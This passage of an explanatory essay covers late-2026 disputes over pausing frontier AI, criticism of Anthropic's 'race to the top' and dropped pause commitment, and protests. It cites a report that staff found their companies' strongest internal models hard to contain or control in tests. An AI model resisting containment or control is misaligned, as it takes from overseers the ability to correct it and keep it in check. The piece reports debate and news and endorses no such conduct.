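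The AI Futures Project disagrees with Amodei mainly about China. He believes that with the right choices companies can make the risks "very small", and he rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose its benefits. The group thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. It therefore wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and convince China that it is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. American companies would resume only if China seemed determined to race anyway, and then as slowly as they could without losing.

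This plan partly addresses Amodei's worry about authoritarian states, since it ends the pause if negotiations fail. But four months of talks would use up between a third and two thirds of the 6-to-12-month lead that makes them possible. Amodei's approach avoids that risk, but it works only if companies can solve the main alignment problems with about a year of extra time. The two sides disagree about pausing mostly because they differ on how much time is needed, and neither can show that its estimate is right.

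### Doubts about the companies

Amodei defends Anthropic's place at the frontier with the "race to the top", the idea that its example pushes other companies towards better practices. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence, which encourages its rivals to race too. He considers even the best current safety practices woefully inadequate, so he doesn't think spreading them justifies encouraging the race. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field and that a company can set an example from second place, but he thinks the example is less powerful from there. He says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replies that it only sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice.

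On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reported that the statement accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the dropped pause commitment. Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark signed the statement, and the Center counted more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November. On 19 November, according to Nolan, more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement.

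Amodei's essay of 30 November answers part of this criticism. Anthropic had accepted a voluntary delay and placed a first, short restriction on using its models to build better ones. But critics of the dropped commitment object that Anthropic no longer has to stop, and a voluntary delay doesn't change that.

On 24 November, Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

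OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it may slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. This last point is a good one, and it limits what the pretraining delay can achieve. The models that worried these employees already exist, so delaying the next one reduces the danger from them only if Anthropic uses the time to control them better. Anthropic's restrictions on releases and internal use address that danger more directly.
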